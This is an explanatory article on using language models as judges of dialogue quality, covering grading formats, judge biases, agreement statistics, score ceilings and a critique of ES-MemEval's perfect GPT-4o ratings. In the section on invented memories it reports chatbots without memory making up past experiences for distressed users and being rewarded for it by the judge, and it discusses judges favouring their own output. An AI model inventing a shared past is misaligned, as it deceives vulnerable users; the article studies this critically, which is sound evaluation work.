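# Commercial language models as judges of dialogue quality: biases, score ceilings and agreement with human raters

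## How a language model grades a conversation

Researchers who build chatbots need to know whether one version holds a better conversation than another. Asking people is the most direct way to find out, but it is slow and costs money, so many researchers now give the conversation and some written criteria to a second language model, which returns a score. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named this practice LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model) in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. The scoring model is called the judge, and is often a strong commercial model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. The chatbot whose conversations it scores is called the system under test. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes LLM-as-a-judge as the dominant way to evaluate language models.

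Language models are especially tempting as judges of chatbots that remember their users, adapt to them or comfort them, because it is much harder to write a program that checks whether a reply to a grieving person was kind than one that checks a sum.

### From transcript to score

A team that wants to compare a companion chatbot with and without memory of earlier conversations first needs conversations to grade. It could recruit people to chat with both versions, but it is cheaper to use a simulated user, which is another language model given a short profile (for example, a 34-year-old nurse who has moved to a new town and sleeps badly) and told to write that person's side of the conversation. In work on emotional support, this is called a simulated seeker. Both versions talk to the same simulated users, which keeps the comparison fair, but the result also depends on how lifelike those users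 are.

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025) used a scripted negotiation exercise from a company that makes communication training. They kept the trainee's lines fixed and had a fine-tuned model write its own version of the other party's reply at each of 23 turns, which let them compare human-written and machine-written replies at the same point in the conversation.

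The judge's prompt contains the transcript, the rubric (the criteria and a description of what each score means) and any other information needed to grade fairly, such as the user's profile or facts from earlier sessions. The whole conversation must go in one prompt. When Zheng and colleagues split a two-turn comparison across two prompts, GPT-4 sometimes attributed an earlier answer to the wrong assistant and graded the follow-up against it.

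The judge writes a short explanation and then a score in a fixed format, so that a program can extract the number. The team repeats this for every conversation and criterion, then averages each system's scores by criterion. An entry such as "empathy 4.31" in a results table is such an average, possibly over hundreds of transcripts that nobody on the team has read.

A language model can give the same conversation different scores if asked to grade it twice. It chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Norman and colleagues cite tests in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

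### Three ways to ask for a verdict

Zheng and colleagues set out three grading formats, which researchers can also combine. In direct rating, the judge gets one conversation and scores it on a fixed scale. An invented prompt might run:

> Read this conversation between a user and a companion chatbot. Rate the chatbot's empathy from 1 (ignores the user's feelings) to 5 (recognises them and responds fittingly). Give your reasons in one sentence, then the number.

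In pairwise comparison, the judge gets two conversations or replies and picks the better one, or calls a tie:

> Conversations A and B show two chatbots with the same user. Which chatbot supported the user better? Reply with A, B or tie.

The remaining format supplies a reference answer, a stored correct answer against which the judge checks the system's own:

> The chatbot had to recall the name of the user's sister, which is Marta. It wrote: "You mean Marta, who lives in Leeds." Does this contain the correct name? Reply with yes or no.

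With many systems, pairwise comparison takes more judgments than direct rating. Rating ten systems on 100 conversations each takes 1,000 judgments. The same systems form 45 pairs, so comparing them takes 4,500 judgments, or 9,000 if the team runs each pair in both orders. However, Zheng and colleagues warn that direct rating may miss small differences between two systems. They also warn that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes, so a 4.3 from one judge is not equivalent to a 4.3 from another.

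Reference answers help a judge model grade questions it might get wrong, and also questions it can answer correctly. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders, for 20 trials. With the standard prompt, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 trials. Some of these were on problems it could solve when asked separately, but the answers it was grading misled it. Telling it to solve the problem first cut the failures to 6. Having it solve the problem in a separate call, then giving it that solution as a reference, cut them to 3. Researchers can store a reference answer to a factual question about a user's sister, but not to a request for comfort, so judges of emotional support mostly work from a rubric alone.

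### From counting words to MT-Bench

Dialogue researchers also used stored answers, less successfully, before language models could act as judges. They borrowed metrics from machine translation and summarisation, chiefly BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE, which compare a chatbot's reply with one stored human reply by the words they share. BLEU, for instance, counts the short word sequences that the two replies have in common.

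In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) showed that word-overlap metrics, which compare a reply's wording with that of a stored reply, are badly suited to conversation. In their example, one speaker suggests going to see a movie. The stored reply declines and asks for something active, while a model's reply accepts and mentions a new film about Turing. Both replies are sensible, but the model's gets a BLEU score of 0. Across replies to Twitter conversations, the best word-overlap metric had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with human ratings, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. On technical support chats from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, no metric had a correlation distinguishable from zero. Disagreement among the human raters doesn't explain these results, because when Liu and colleagues split the raters at random into two groups, the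 groups' scores correlated at about 0.95. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017) repeated the comparison on 4,104 replies and found even lower correlations for the word-overlap metrics.

Good replies in an open conversation can have almost no words in common, but a model that can process meaning might still be able to grade them. To test this with MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, divided equally among eight categories (writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, science and the humanities). One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers, casting about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged the same pairs. Agreement here means the probability that two randomly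 chosen judges of the given kinds return the same verdict on a random question.

| Agreement on the first turn | Ties included | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (pairwise comparison) and a human | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 (direct rating, converted to pairs) and a human | 60% | 85% |
| Two humans | 63% | 81% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |

The figures for the second turn were much the same. GPT-4 therefore agreed with a person about as often as two people agreed with each other. This result, usually cited as "over 80%" agreement, made the method respectable.

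GPT-4's 85% agreement with humans leaves out ties, which shrinks the comparison from 1,343 votes to 859, so it describes the roughly two thirds of cases in which both sides had a clear preference. Zheng and colleagues also asked their labellers to use the tie button sparingly, and a different instruction might have changed both the GPT-4-human and human-human figures. They point out that the human-human figure may also be too low. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, while a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. A judge can therefore exceed the human-human figure just by siding with majorities.

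The six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, a base model not trained as an assistant. Excluding ties, GPT-4's agreement with humans rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The 70% figure is more relevant to a team comparing two variants of its own chatbot.

For companion chatbots, a more important limitation is that MT-Bench tests only two-turn conversations, with no earlier session to remember, no particular person whom a reply must suit, and nobody in distress. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that they combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one overall verdict, so their agreement figures don't apply to separate scores for qualities such as memory and empathy.

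Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, ran 11 judges on 20 datasets with existing human ratings. GPT-4o's rank correlation with people was 0.69 on DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations, and 0.66 on Switchboard, a corpus of telephone talk. It was only 0.22 on Persona Chat, whose speakers each have a short invented biography, and 0.26 on Topical Chat. People also agreed less with each other on those two sets, but a single rater still correlated with the pooled human ratings at 0.61 and 0.56. Every judge had trouble rating how engaging a reply was. All the judges also agreed less with experts than with non-experts, which is a reason to doubt that they could stand in for a psychiatrist.

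### Known biases and how to catch them

A judge can also err in a consistent direction, and averaging over more conversations won't remove that bias. Most tests for such biases give the judge a pair with a known correct verdict, change something that should not matter, and check whether the verdict changes.

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer a reply because it comes first, or because it comes second. To detect it, researchers run each pair in both orders and count how often the verdict changes. Zheng and colleagues made the test difficult by using GPT-3.5 to write two similar answers to the same question. GPT-4 returned the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, and Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, 24%. Consistency was much lower on open-ended writing questions (42%) than on maths (86%), and conversation is closer to writing. Norman and colleagues measured the bias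 in 21 newer judges as the distance between 0.5 and the share of wins for the first slot. It was 0.045 for GPT-4o and ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small open model Qwen 3 8B. Qwen also had the highest repeatability of the judges they reran (0.992), which is compatible with strong position bias because a judge that always picked the first reply would repeat itself perfectly. The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same reply wins both times.

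Length bias is a preference for longer replies whatever they contain. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing lists and padded each by adding a reworded copy of the list in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, GPT-4 only 9%. Whether the problem has since gone away depends on how one looks. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length with the verdict on ordinary MT-Bench pairs and found almost nothing, below 0.011 for every judge. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, instead built pairs in which one reply was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so that a fair judge should call a tie. The bias score is

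$$b = P(\text{judge prefers the longer reply}) - P(\text{judge prefers the shorter reply})$$

and runs from −1 to 1. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Llama had shown next to no length effect in Norman and colleagues' test. Probably real differences in quality swamp the effect in ordinary pairs, and it surfaces once the content is equal, which is about where two good chatbots stand.

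Soumik found a stronger version of the same pattern for formatting. Four of five judges clearly favoured a reply with markdown headings and lists over the same content in plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76; GPT-4o scored +0.10. Two human annotators, on a sample of the pairs, chose the formatted version only 57% of the time. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) also lists sentiment bias, a preference for replies that express positive or negative emotion, which is even more relevant to emotional support. A judge with that bias could give a chatbot a high empathy score for gushing.

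Self-preference means that a judge scores output from its own model or model family higher than the output's quality warrants. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that their data could not settle whether the models show self-preference. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a judge may prefer its own text because that text is better. Detecting self-preference therefore requires an outside measure of quality, such as human ratings of the same replies, to check whether the judge favours its own text more than the human raters do.

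Leniency is simpler. It is the judge's average score minus the average human score for the same conversations,

$$\text{leniency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(j_i - h_i)$$

where $j_i$ and $h_i$ are the judge's and the human score for conversation $i$. A negative value means that the judge is stricter than people. If the judge is equally lenient towards every system, the ranking survives and only the level is wrong. If it is more lenient towards fluent systems than clumsy ones, the ranking goes too.

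A halo effect occurs when one overall impression drives scores on criteria that the judge should rate separately. For example, a chatbot that sounds warm may also get high marks for memory. The first check is to correlate the judge's scores on different criteria, though some correlation is legitimate because good replies tend to be good in several ways. In the human ratings that Lu and colleagues collected, overall quality correlated at 0.66 with how interesting a reply was, 0.57 with how well it kept to the context, and 0.50 with how natural it sounded. If the judge's correlations are well above the human ones for the same replies, that may indicate a halo effect. A more direct check is to make one quality worse, for instance by replacing a remembered name with a wrong one, and see whether the empathy score also falls.

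Finally, a judge may call ties too rarely. It then picks a winner between replies that people find equally good, and any other small bias can determine which one wins. Pairs with the same content in different words test for this better than identical replies, which even the judges of 2023 called ties. Comparing the judge's share of ties with the human share also works better. The swap rule complicates both tests because it counts every flipped verdict as a tie, so a judge that never calls a tie can appear to rate two replies as equal when it has only given contradictory verdicts.

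### Measuring agreement with people

All of these checks rely on human ratings, and the same judge can look excellent or useless depending on how a researcher compares its scores with the human ones. Suppose a judge and a human rater both score $n$ conversations.

Exact agreement is the share of conversations with identical scores. It doesn't account for how far apart the other scores are or how many would match by chance.

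The mean absolute difference,

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|j_i - h_i|$$

gives the typical size of a disagreement in points on the scale. It misses the direction, so a lenient judge and an erratic one can have the same value.

Spearman correlation ranks the conversations once by the judge's scores and once by the human's, and correlates the ranks. Without tied scores this comes to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

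with $d_i$ the difference between the two ranks of conversation $i$. Five-point scales produce plenty of tied scores, so in practice researchers give tied conversations their average rank and compute an ordinary correlation on the ranks. Spearman misses any constant offset. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for German legal reasoning, reports absolute differences alongside correlations for this reason: a judge that is always too strict by the same amount can correlate highly with people and still be far from their scale.

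Cohen's kappa subtracts luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the exact agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if both raters kept their own score frequencies but assigned the scores at random. To calculate $P_e$, the share of conversations to which the judge gives each score is multiplied by the share to which the human gives it, and the products are added. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike, so 4 against 5 counts as badly as 1 against 5. In weighted kappa, the penalty grows with the distance between the two scores or with its square, so near misses get partial credit.

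Norman and colleagues reran MT-Bench with 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The judges had exact agreement of 79% to 85% with people, but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for the gap, can explain only part of it. With chance agreement at one third, the value they assume, GPT-4o's 83% exact agreement would give a kappa of 0.75. Its actual kappa of 0.45 corresponds to a raw agreement of about 63%, close to what GPT-4 reached in 2023 with ties included. A good part of the gap seems to come from ties, because their exact agreement leaves out the pairs that humans called a tie and their kappa apparently keeps them.

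In the same rerun, GPT-5.4 agreed with human preferences on MT-Bench conversations about as well as GPT-4o, which was released almost two years earlier (kappa 0.46 against 0.45). On JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong, kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.61. Newer judges have become much better at spotting errors but hardly better at matching human preferences, perhaps because people disagree too much among themselves for agreement to rise much further.

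Kappa becomes unstable when nearly all scores are the same, as dialogue scores tend to be, because $P_e$ approaches $P_o$. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of summaries of court decisions, reports a kappa of −0.11 for one criterion even though exact agreement was 78.6% and no two scores differed by more than a point. Some researchers switch to measures with a different chance term in such cases. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement and two of these measures, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, instead of kappa.

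The intraclass correlation, or ICC, asks how much of the variation in scores comes from the conversations themselves. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, write each score as a sum of the overall mean, the true deviation of conversation $i$, the constant bias of rater $j$, and noise. With $\sigma_r^2$, $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_v^2$ for the variances of the last three, the two forms are

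$$\text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_v^2} \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{absolute}} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_v^2}$$

To estimate them from $k$ raters and $n$ conversations, one runs an analysis of variance and takes the mean squares between conversations ($MS_B$), between raters ($MS_R$) and for the residual error ($MS_E$):

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{MS_B - MS_E}{MS_B + (k-1)MS_E}$$

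$$\text{ICC}_{\text{absolute}} = \frac{MS_B - MS_E}{MS_B + (k-1)MS_E + \frac{k}{n}(MS_R - MS_E)}$$

Differences in leniency between raters count as error in the absolute form of the ICC but don't affect the consistency form, so Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both and treating a clear gap between them as a sign of systematic bias. Both forms also depend on how much the conversations vary in quality. If the conversations are all about equally good, $\sigma_r^2$ is small and the ICC is low even when the raters never differ by more than a point.

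Two hypothetical judges show how much the measures can differ. The lenient judge scores four conversations 2, 3, 4 and 5, where the human gave 1, 2, 3 and 4. The crowded judge and the human both score twenty conversations, and each gives nineteen 5s and one 4, but they give the 4 to different conversations.

| Measure | Lenient judge | Crowded judge |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 90% |
| Mean absolute difference | 1.00 | 0.10 |
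| Spearman correlation | 1.00 | −0.05 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| Cohen's kappa, squared weights | 0.71 | −0.05 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 | −0.05 |
| ICC, absolute | 0.77 | −0.06 |

The lenient judge would rank four chatbots perfectly even though its scores never match the human's. The crowded judge gives the same score as the human nine times out of ten but doesn't separate a good conversation from a slightly worse one. Real judges can show nearly as large a gap between ranking and scoring. In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a judge counted errors in summaries of psychiatric records. It ordered the summaries much as the human annotator did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.77, but it reported on average 4.3 errors too many per summary, and its absolute ICC was 0.105.

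### When the scale runs out

When a judge's scores bunch at the top of the scale, they hide real differences between systems. This is called a ceiling effect. Clinical researchers have long known the problem from patient questionnaires and have a rule of thumb for it. *Implications for post critical illness trial design*, a study of recovery after sepsis, treats the effect as relevant when more than 15% of participants reach the best possible score. By that standard, a judge that gives full marks to 20% of conversations needs closer examination.

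A score ceiling can occur because the task was easy and the conversations really are that good, because the rubric sets such a low standard for its top score that any competent reply earns it, or because the judge is lenient. The average looks the same in all three cases, and the most direct way to tell whether the judge is lenient is to compare its scores with human ratings of the same conversations. In a study by Lu and colleagues, the judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave every reply the maximum score for being understandable, and human raters also scored nearly all of them high. The criterion was therefore too easy for modern systems, and the judge was not obviously at fault. Lu and colleagues could not report a correlation for that criterion because correlation is undefined when all of the judge's scores are identical.

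If a system averages 5.00 out of 5 over 100 conversations, the judge must have given it the top score every time, because a single 4 would lower the average to 4.99. When two systems both average 5.00, the averages don't show whether they are equally good or one is far better.

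## Memory, personalisation and emotional support rated together: the perfect scores in ES-MemEval

*ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots that comfort the same person over many months. GPT-4o rates each conversation from 1 to 5 for long-term memory, personalisation and emotional support. When GPT-4o was also the chatbot under test, it averaged 5.00 on all three scales, both with the user's full history in its prompt and with only a few retrieved sessions.

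### The users and their conversations

The benchmark has 18 virtual users and 401 chat sessions, about 22 per user, spread over about 15 months. Each user's history averages about 13,300 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads), or very roughly 10,000 words.

Chen and colleagues created each user by combining several short conversations from ESConv, a crowdsourced collection of emotional support chats, into one person with a job, relationships and core beliefs. The original conversations came from different people and had no common story, so GPT-4o drafted a timeline for each user, with 24.8 events on average, and then wrote further sessions from it. Human annotators corrected the timelines and reviewed the sessions.

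The users mention important things in passing and rarely repeat them. In one excerpt, a sister's engagement overwhelms the user, and the reason is clear only to someone who remembers a breakup from months before. Testing recall of the sister's name would not measure this kind of memory.

Chen and colleagues set three tasks. In question answering, the system under test answers 1,209 questions about the users, and GPT-4o scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 against a reference answer. In summarisation, the system writes 125 summaries that span several sessions, and GPT-4o scores them from 0 to 5 against reference summaries. The perfect scores come from the dialogue task, which has 34 scenarios and no reference answers. GPT-4o plays the user, based on a description of the topic and the user's physical and mental state, and talks to the system for about 20 turns.

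The five models were Mistral-8B, Phi-3-Medium, Mistral-24B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. None is newer than March 2025. Each ran in three set-ups: with no memory of earlier sessions, with the full history in its prompt, and with retrieval, where a search program picks the four most relevant sessions and supplies only those.

### What the judge had to look for

The judge gives a whole number from 1 to 5 on each scale. In the condensed prompt that Chen and colleagues print, the criteria come to this:

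- **Memory:** the chatbot recalls the user's past experiences accurately and works them into the conversation. Omissions, inaccuracies and vague or incomplete references lower the score.
- **Personalisation:** the replies fit the user's experiences, personality and preferences, and offer concrete guidance. Generic or template replies can get at most 3.
- **Emotional support:** the chatbot offers empathy, reassurance or encouragement that refers explicitly to the user's experiences and feelings. Limited, generic or cold replies lower the score.

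Capping generic replies at 3 is sensible because it stops a judge from rewarding fluent sympathy that would suit anybody. But the condensed rubric doesn't describe what separates a 4 from a 5. It mostly lists deductions for faults, so a judge that finds no fault has no basis for scoring below 5. A top score then means only that the judge found nothing wrong, which is a much lower standard than being as good as a chatbot could be.

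GPT-4o was also used in nearly every stage besides the judging. It drafted the timelines, the later sessions and the 34 scenarios, which people then revised. It simulated the user and was one of the five systems under test. In the results for GPT-4o itself, the same model therefore largely wrote the user's life story, wrote both sides of the conversation and graded it.

GPT-4o may favour its own responses under that arrangement, but only experiments with an outside measure of quality could show whether it does. In the no-memory set-up, it rated GPT-3.5-turbo, Mistral-8B and Phi-3-Medium above itself for emotional support, which is some evidence against a blanket preference.

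### The ratings

Each cell gives the averages for memory, personalisation and emotional support, in that order.

| System | No memory | Full history | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 2.42 / 2.79 / 3.26 | 4.53 / 4.58 / 4.58 | 4.63 / 4.74 / 4.74 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 2.90 / 3.53 / 3.21 | 3.68 / 4.05 / 3.90 | 4.37 / 4.58 / 4.42 |
| Mistral-24B | 1.42 / 2.84 / 2.53 | 4.37 / 4.42 / 4.32 | 4.90 / 4.90 / 4.90 |
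| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.95 / 3.79 / 3.32 | 4.68 / 4.74 / 4.68 | 4.63 / 4.74 / 4.68 |
| GPT-4o | 1.84 / 3.32 / 2.79 | 5.00 / 5.00 / 5.00 | 5.00 / 5.00 / 5.00 |

GPT-4o's scores have no variance with either full history or retrieval, so no statistical test can compare the two set-ups. Chen and colleagues describe them as comparable overall, with retrieval slightly ahead in some cases. For models with room to improve, the difference was sometimes large. Retrieval raised Phi-3-Medium's memory score from 3.68 to 4.37 and Mistral-24B's from 4.37 to 4.90. The scale could not have shown a similar gain for GPT-4o.

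Mistral-24B with retrieval was almost as close to the limit. An average of 4.90 means at least about 90% of the scores were 5s, because every other score is at least one point lower.

It is also unclear how many conversations the averages cover. An average of 34 whole numbers can be 1.41 or 1.44 but not 1.42, which is Mistral-24B's memory score without history, and many other entries are also impossible with 34. Nearly all of them fit an average of 19 whole numbers. The only exceptions end in .90, and those fit too if somebody rounded twice (from 4.8947 to 4.895 to 4.90). Perhaps the averages cover only 19 of the scenarios, though this is hard to reconcile with the human check described below, which covered 30 dialogues. If 19 is right, GPT-4o's lead over Mistral-24B with retrieval is a total of two points on each scale across all the conversations.

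The same judge gave GPT-4o much lower scores when it had a reference answer to compare with. On questions about the same 18 users, GPT-4o averaged 1.25 out of 2 without retrieval and 1.33 with it. On summaries, the averages were 2.36 and 2.93 out of 5. These tasks are probably harder than a supportive chat, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they show that GPT-4o does not always give itself full marks.

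They also show a weakness that doesn't appear in the dialogue ratings, where GPT-4o scores 5.00 for memory both with and without retrieval. Some of the questions ask for information that the sessions don't contain, and the right response is to decline to answer. GPT-4o's score on those questions fell from 1.67 to 1.30 when it had retrieval, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the retrieved text encourages overconfident answers. The drop matters a good deal to someone choosing a memory system for a support chatbot.

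### A memory score of 5.00 and a recall of 0.38

Chen and colleagues also used a more mechanical method to measure memory use in the same dialogue task. From the earlier sessions related to the scenario, they take a list of observations, which are short factual statements about the user's state, experiences or circumstances. At each turn, Mistral-24B rates every observation as irrelevant (0), partly relevant (0.5) or fully relevant (1) to what the user has just written. It then judges whether the chatbot's reply used the relevant ones, explicitly or implicitly. Observation recall is the share of fully relevant observations that the replies used. A weighted score also counts the partly relevant ones.

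Each cell gives recall and then the weighted score.

| System | No memory | Full history | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 0.28 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.35 | 0.34 / 0.40 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.25 / 0.26 | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.29 / 0.32 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.35 / 0.41 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.26 / 0.30 | 0.31 / 0.34 | 0.37 / 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 / 0.29 | 0.35 / 0.36 | 0.38 / 0.45 |

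GPT-4o used 35% of the fully relevant observations with its full history and 38% with retrieval. These percentages and the memory scores measure different things, so the percentages don't show that the perfect scores are wrong or that GPT-4o forgets nearly two thirds of what matters.

Suppose a user writes that her sister's engagement party is next week, and three observations are fully relevant: she went through a breakup in the spring, she has argued with her sister, and she sleeps badly before family events. A good reply might gently mention only the breakup. Its recall would be one third, but a judge could reasonably give it a 5 for memory. A reply that mentioned all three would have perfect recall but might feel intrusive. Recall also doesn't penalise false statements, so a reply could use one observation correctly and invent two others without lowering its recall.

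The recall figures are also hard to interpret. Models with no access to earlier sessions still scored 0.20 to 0.28, which can't come from memory. Chen and colleagues attribute the higher of these scores mostly to invented experiences, and users probably also repeat some of the facts during the conversation. GPT-4o's 0.38 therefore has to be compared with its 0.23 without memory. Nobody knows what an attentive human counsellor would score. Chen and colleagues also compared only GPT-4o's ratings with human ones, so Mistral-24B's decisions about relevance and use weren't checked against human judgement. Mistral-24B was also one of the systems tested, although its own score wasn't the highest.

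The average memory rating and observation recall agree fairly well on which set-ups are better, with a correlation of 0.91 across the 15 combinations of model and set-up. This is some reassurance about the judge, because Mistral-24B comes from a different company and also scored GPT-4o with retrieval highest, though only by 0.38 to 0.37 over GPT-3.5-turbo with retrieval.

When ratings are near the top of the scale, only the mechanical measure distinguishes the set-ups. All five models score higher on it with retrieval than with full history. GPT-4o's weighted score rose from 0.36 to 0.45 with retrieval while its ratings stayed at 5.00, and GPT-3.5-turbo's rose from 0.34 to 0.44 while its memory rating fell from 4.68 to 4.63.

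GPT-3.5-turbo's rating of 4.68 with "full history" is also odd because the model can have seen at most about a third of any user's history. Chen and colleagues give it a context window (the most text it can take in at once) of 4,000 tokens, and the histories run from 11,000 to 19,000. It still got a higher memory score than both Mistral models, whose windows could hold the full histories. GPT-4o's window of 16,000 tokens was also too small for the longest ones. Perhaps the part that fitted usually contained what the scenario needed. But a chatbot can get a 5 for memory without having the user's whole history, and a judge that can't see the history can't mark the chatbot down for what is missing.

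### Good marks for invented memories

The no-memory baseline also tests the judge. A chatbot that has never seen the earlier sessions can't recall anything from them, so its memory score should be close to 1. Mistral-24B got 1.42 and GPT-4o 1.84, which is about right, but GPT-3.5-turbo got 2.95 and Phi-3-Medium 2.90. Chen and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the models' tendency to make up plausible experiences for the user and refer to them as if they remembered.

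GPT-3.5-turbo's observation recall doesn't suggest that it guessed much better than the others. Without memory, it used 26% of the relevant observations, compared with 23% for GPT-4o and 28% for Mistral-8B, whose memory rating was only 2.42. The memory rating seems to have depended on how much the chatbot talked about a shared past, whether or not that past existed.

The rubric tells the judge to lower the score for inaccuracies. The most likely reason it didn't is that it had nothing to check the references against. The printed question-answering prompt lists its inputs (the question, the reference answer and the system's answer), but the printed dialogue prompt is shortened and lists none, so we can't tell from it whether GPT-4o saw the user's earlier sessions when it judged. Chen and colleagues released their code and promised the full prompts with it, which makes the code release the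 first place to check before relying on the memory scores.

Without the history, a judge can only assess whether a reference to the past sounds plausible. GPT-4o played the simulated user with the details of the scenario in its prompt, so it might object to a false memory and reveal the error. But a language model told to act as someone seeking comfort may well go along with the false memory, and then the transcript won't show the mistake.

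A judge that saw the history might also have given a score of 2.95, if it was lenient or if some of the invented memories happened to be close to the truth. An easy way to separate the two possibilities is to replace a correct memory in a conversation with a false but plausible one, then have the judge score both versions with and without the earlier sessions in its prompt. If the false version loses points only when the sessions are included, the judge can detect invented memories but needs the earlier sessions to do so.

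If Chen and colleagues' explanation is right, the judge rewarded the wrong behaviour by rating models that invented past details above the more restrained GPT-4o. For a person in distress, a chatbot that admits it has no record of earlier conversations is surely better than one that confidently brings up a divorce that never happened. GPT-3.5-turbo scored higher than GPT-4o not only on memory but also on personalisation (3.79 against 3.32) and emotional support (3.32 against 2.79).

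### Does memory drive personalisation?

Chen and colleagues report a strong correlation between the memory and personalisation ratings, and they take this to mean that good personalisation depends on accurate recall. They suggest that emotional support is less sensitive to memory, because a chatbot can partly rely on general strategies such as reassurance.

Giving a model the user's history raised its personalisation score in all five cases, by between 0.52 and 1.79 points. The history was the only thing that changed, so it caused the higher personalisation ratings from this judge.

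The ratings don't confirm the contrast with emotional support. The table below shows how much each average rose between no memory and full history.

| System | Memory | Personalisation | Emotional support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | +2.11 | +1.79 | +1.32 |
| Phi-3-Medium | +0.78 | +0.52 | +0.69 |
| Mistral-24B | +2.95 | +1.58 | +1.79 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +1.73 | +0.95 | +1.36 |
| GPT-4o | +3.16 | +1.68 | +2.21 |

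Emotional support rose more than personalisation in four of the five models, both with full history and with retrieval. Across all 15 combinations of model and set-up, memory correlates at 0.97 with personalisation and at 0.99 with emotional support. These results therefore support the claim that memory drives personalisation no more strongly than the claim that it drives emotional support.

The rubric would produce much of this pattern by itself, though a chatbot may also comfort people better when it knows their story. All three criteria reward references to the user's experiences: memory is scored on recalling them, personalisation on fitting replies to them, and emotional support on grounding empathy in them. One sentence about last spring's breakup can therefore earn credit under all three. The finding that personalisation depends on memory follows partly from how Chen and colleagues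 defined personalisation.

A halo effect is another possible explanation. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests for it by adding a favourable or unfavourable description of an unrelated attribute and checking whether the rating changes. A similar test for ES-MemEval would make the chatbot's replies warmer or colder while keeping everything it remembers. If there is no halo effect, the memory score should not change.

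High correlations between scales can't settle the question, as Sunkavalli (2026) shows with student essays in *LLM Judges as Raters*. Twelve language models scored 977 Portuguese essays on the five competencies of the Brazilian school-leaving exam. The average correlation between competencies in each judge's raw scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, but the human scores also correlated, at 0.64. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to remove each essay's general quality and each judge's severity. After that, the correlations between competencies averaged 0.26.

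Trained human raters had higher figures than the language models on two sets of English essays where both scored the same traits. On one set, the models' median was 0.19, while the human raters came to 0.36 and 0.47. On the other, the models' median was 0.37, while the human raters came to 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli concludes that there is no credible evidence of more halo in language models than in trained people, and treats the question as open. The twelve judges did not include GPT-4o, and scoring essays is very different from scoring conversations about grief.

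The ES-MemEval judge gives all three scores in one response, which makes it more likely that a single impression influences all of them. When Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges score each competency in a separate call, the median leftover correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) asks for one criterion at a time by default to limit this effect.

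The ES-MemEval ratings give some evidence against a complete halo effect, in which the judge would score all three scales from one overall impression. Without memory, GPT-4o got 1.84 for memory and 3.32 for personalisation, and Mistral-24B got 1.42 and 2.84. With memory, the three averages lie within about 0.1 of each other in eight of the ten rows. A halo could cause this, but so could the ceiling, since three scores that all approach 5 have to approach one another.

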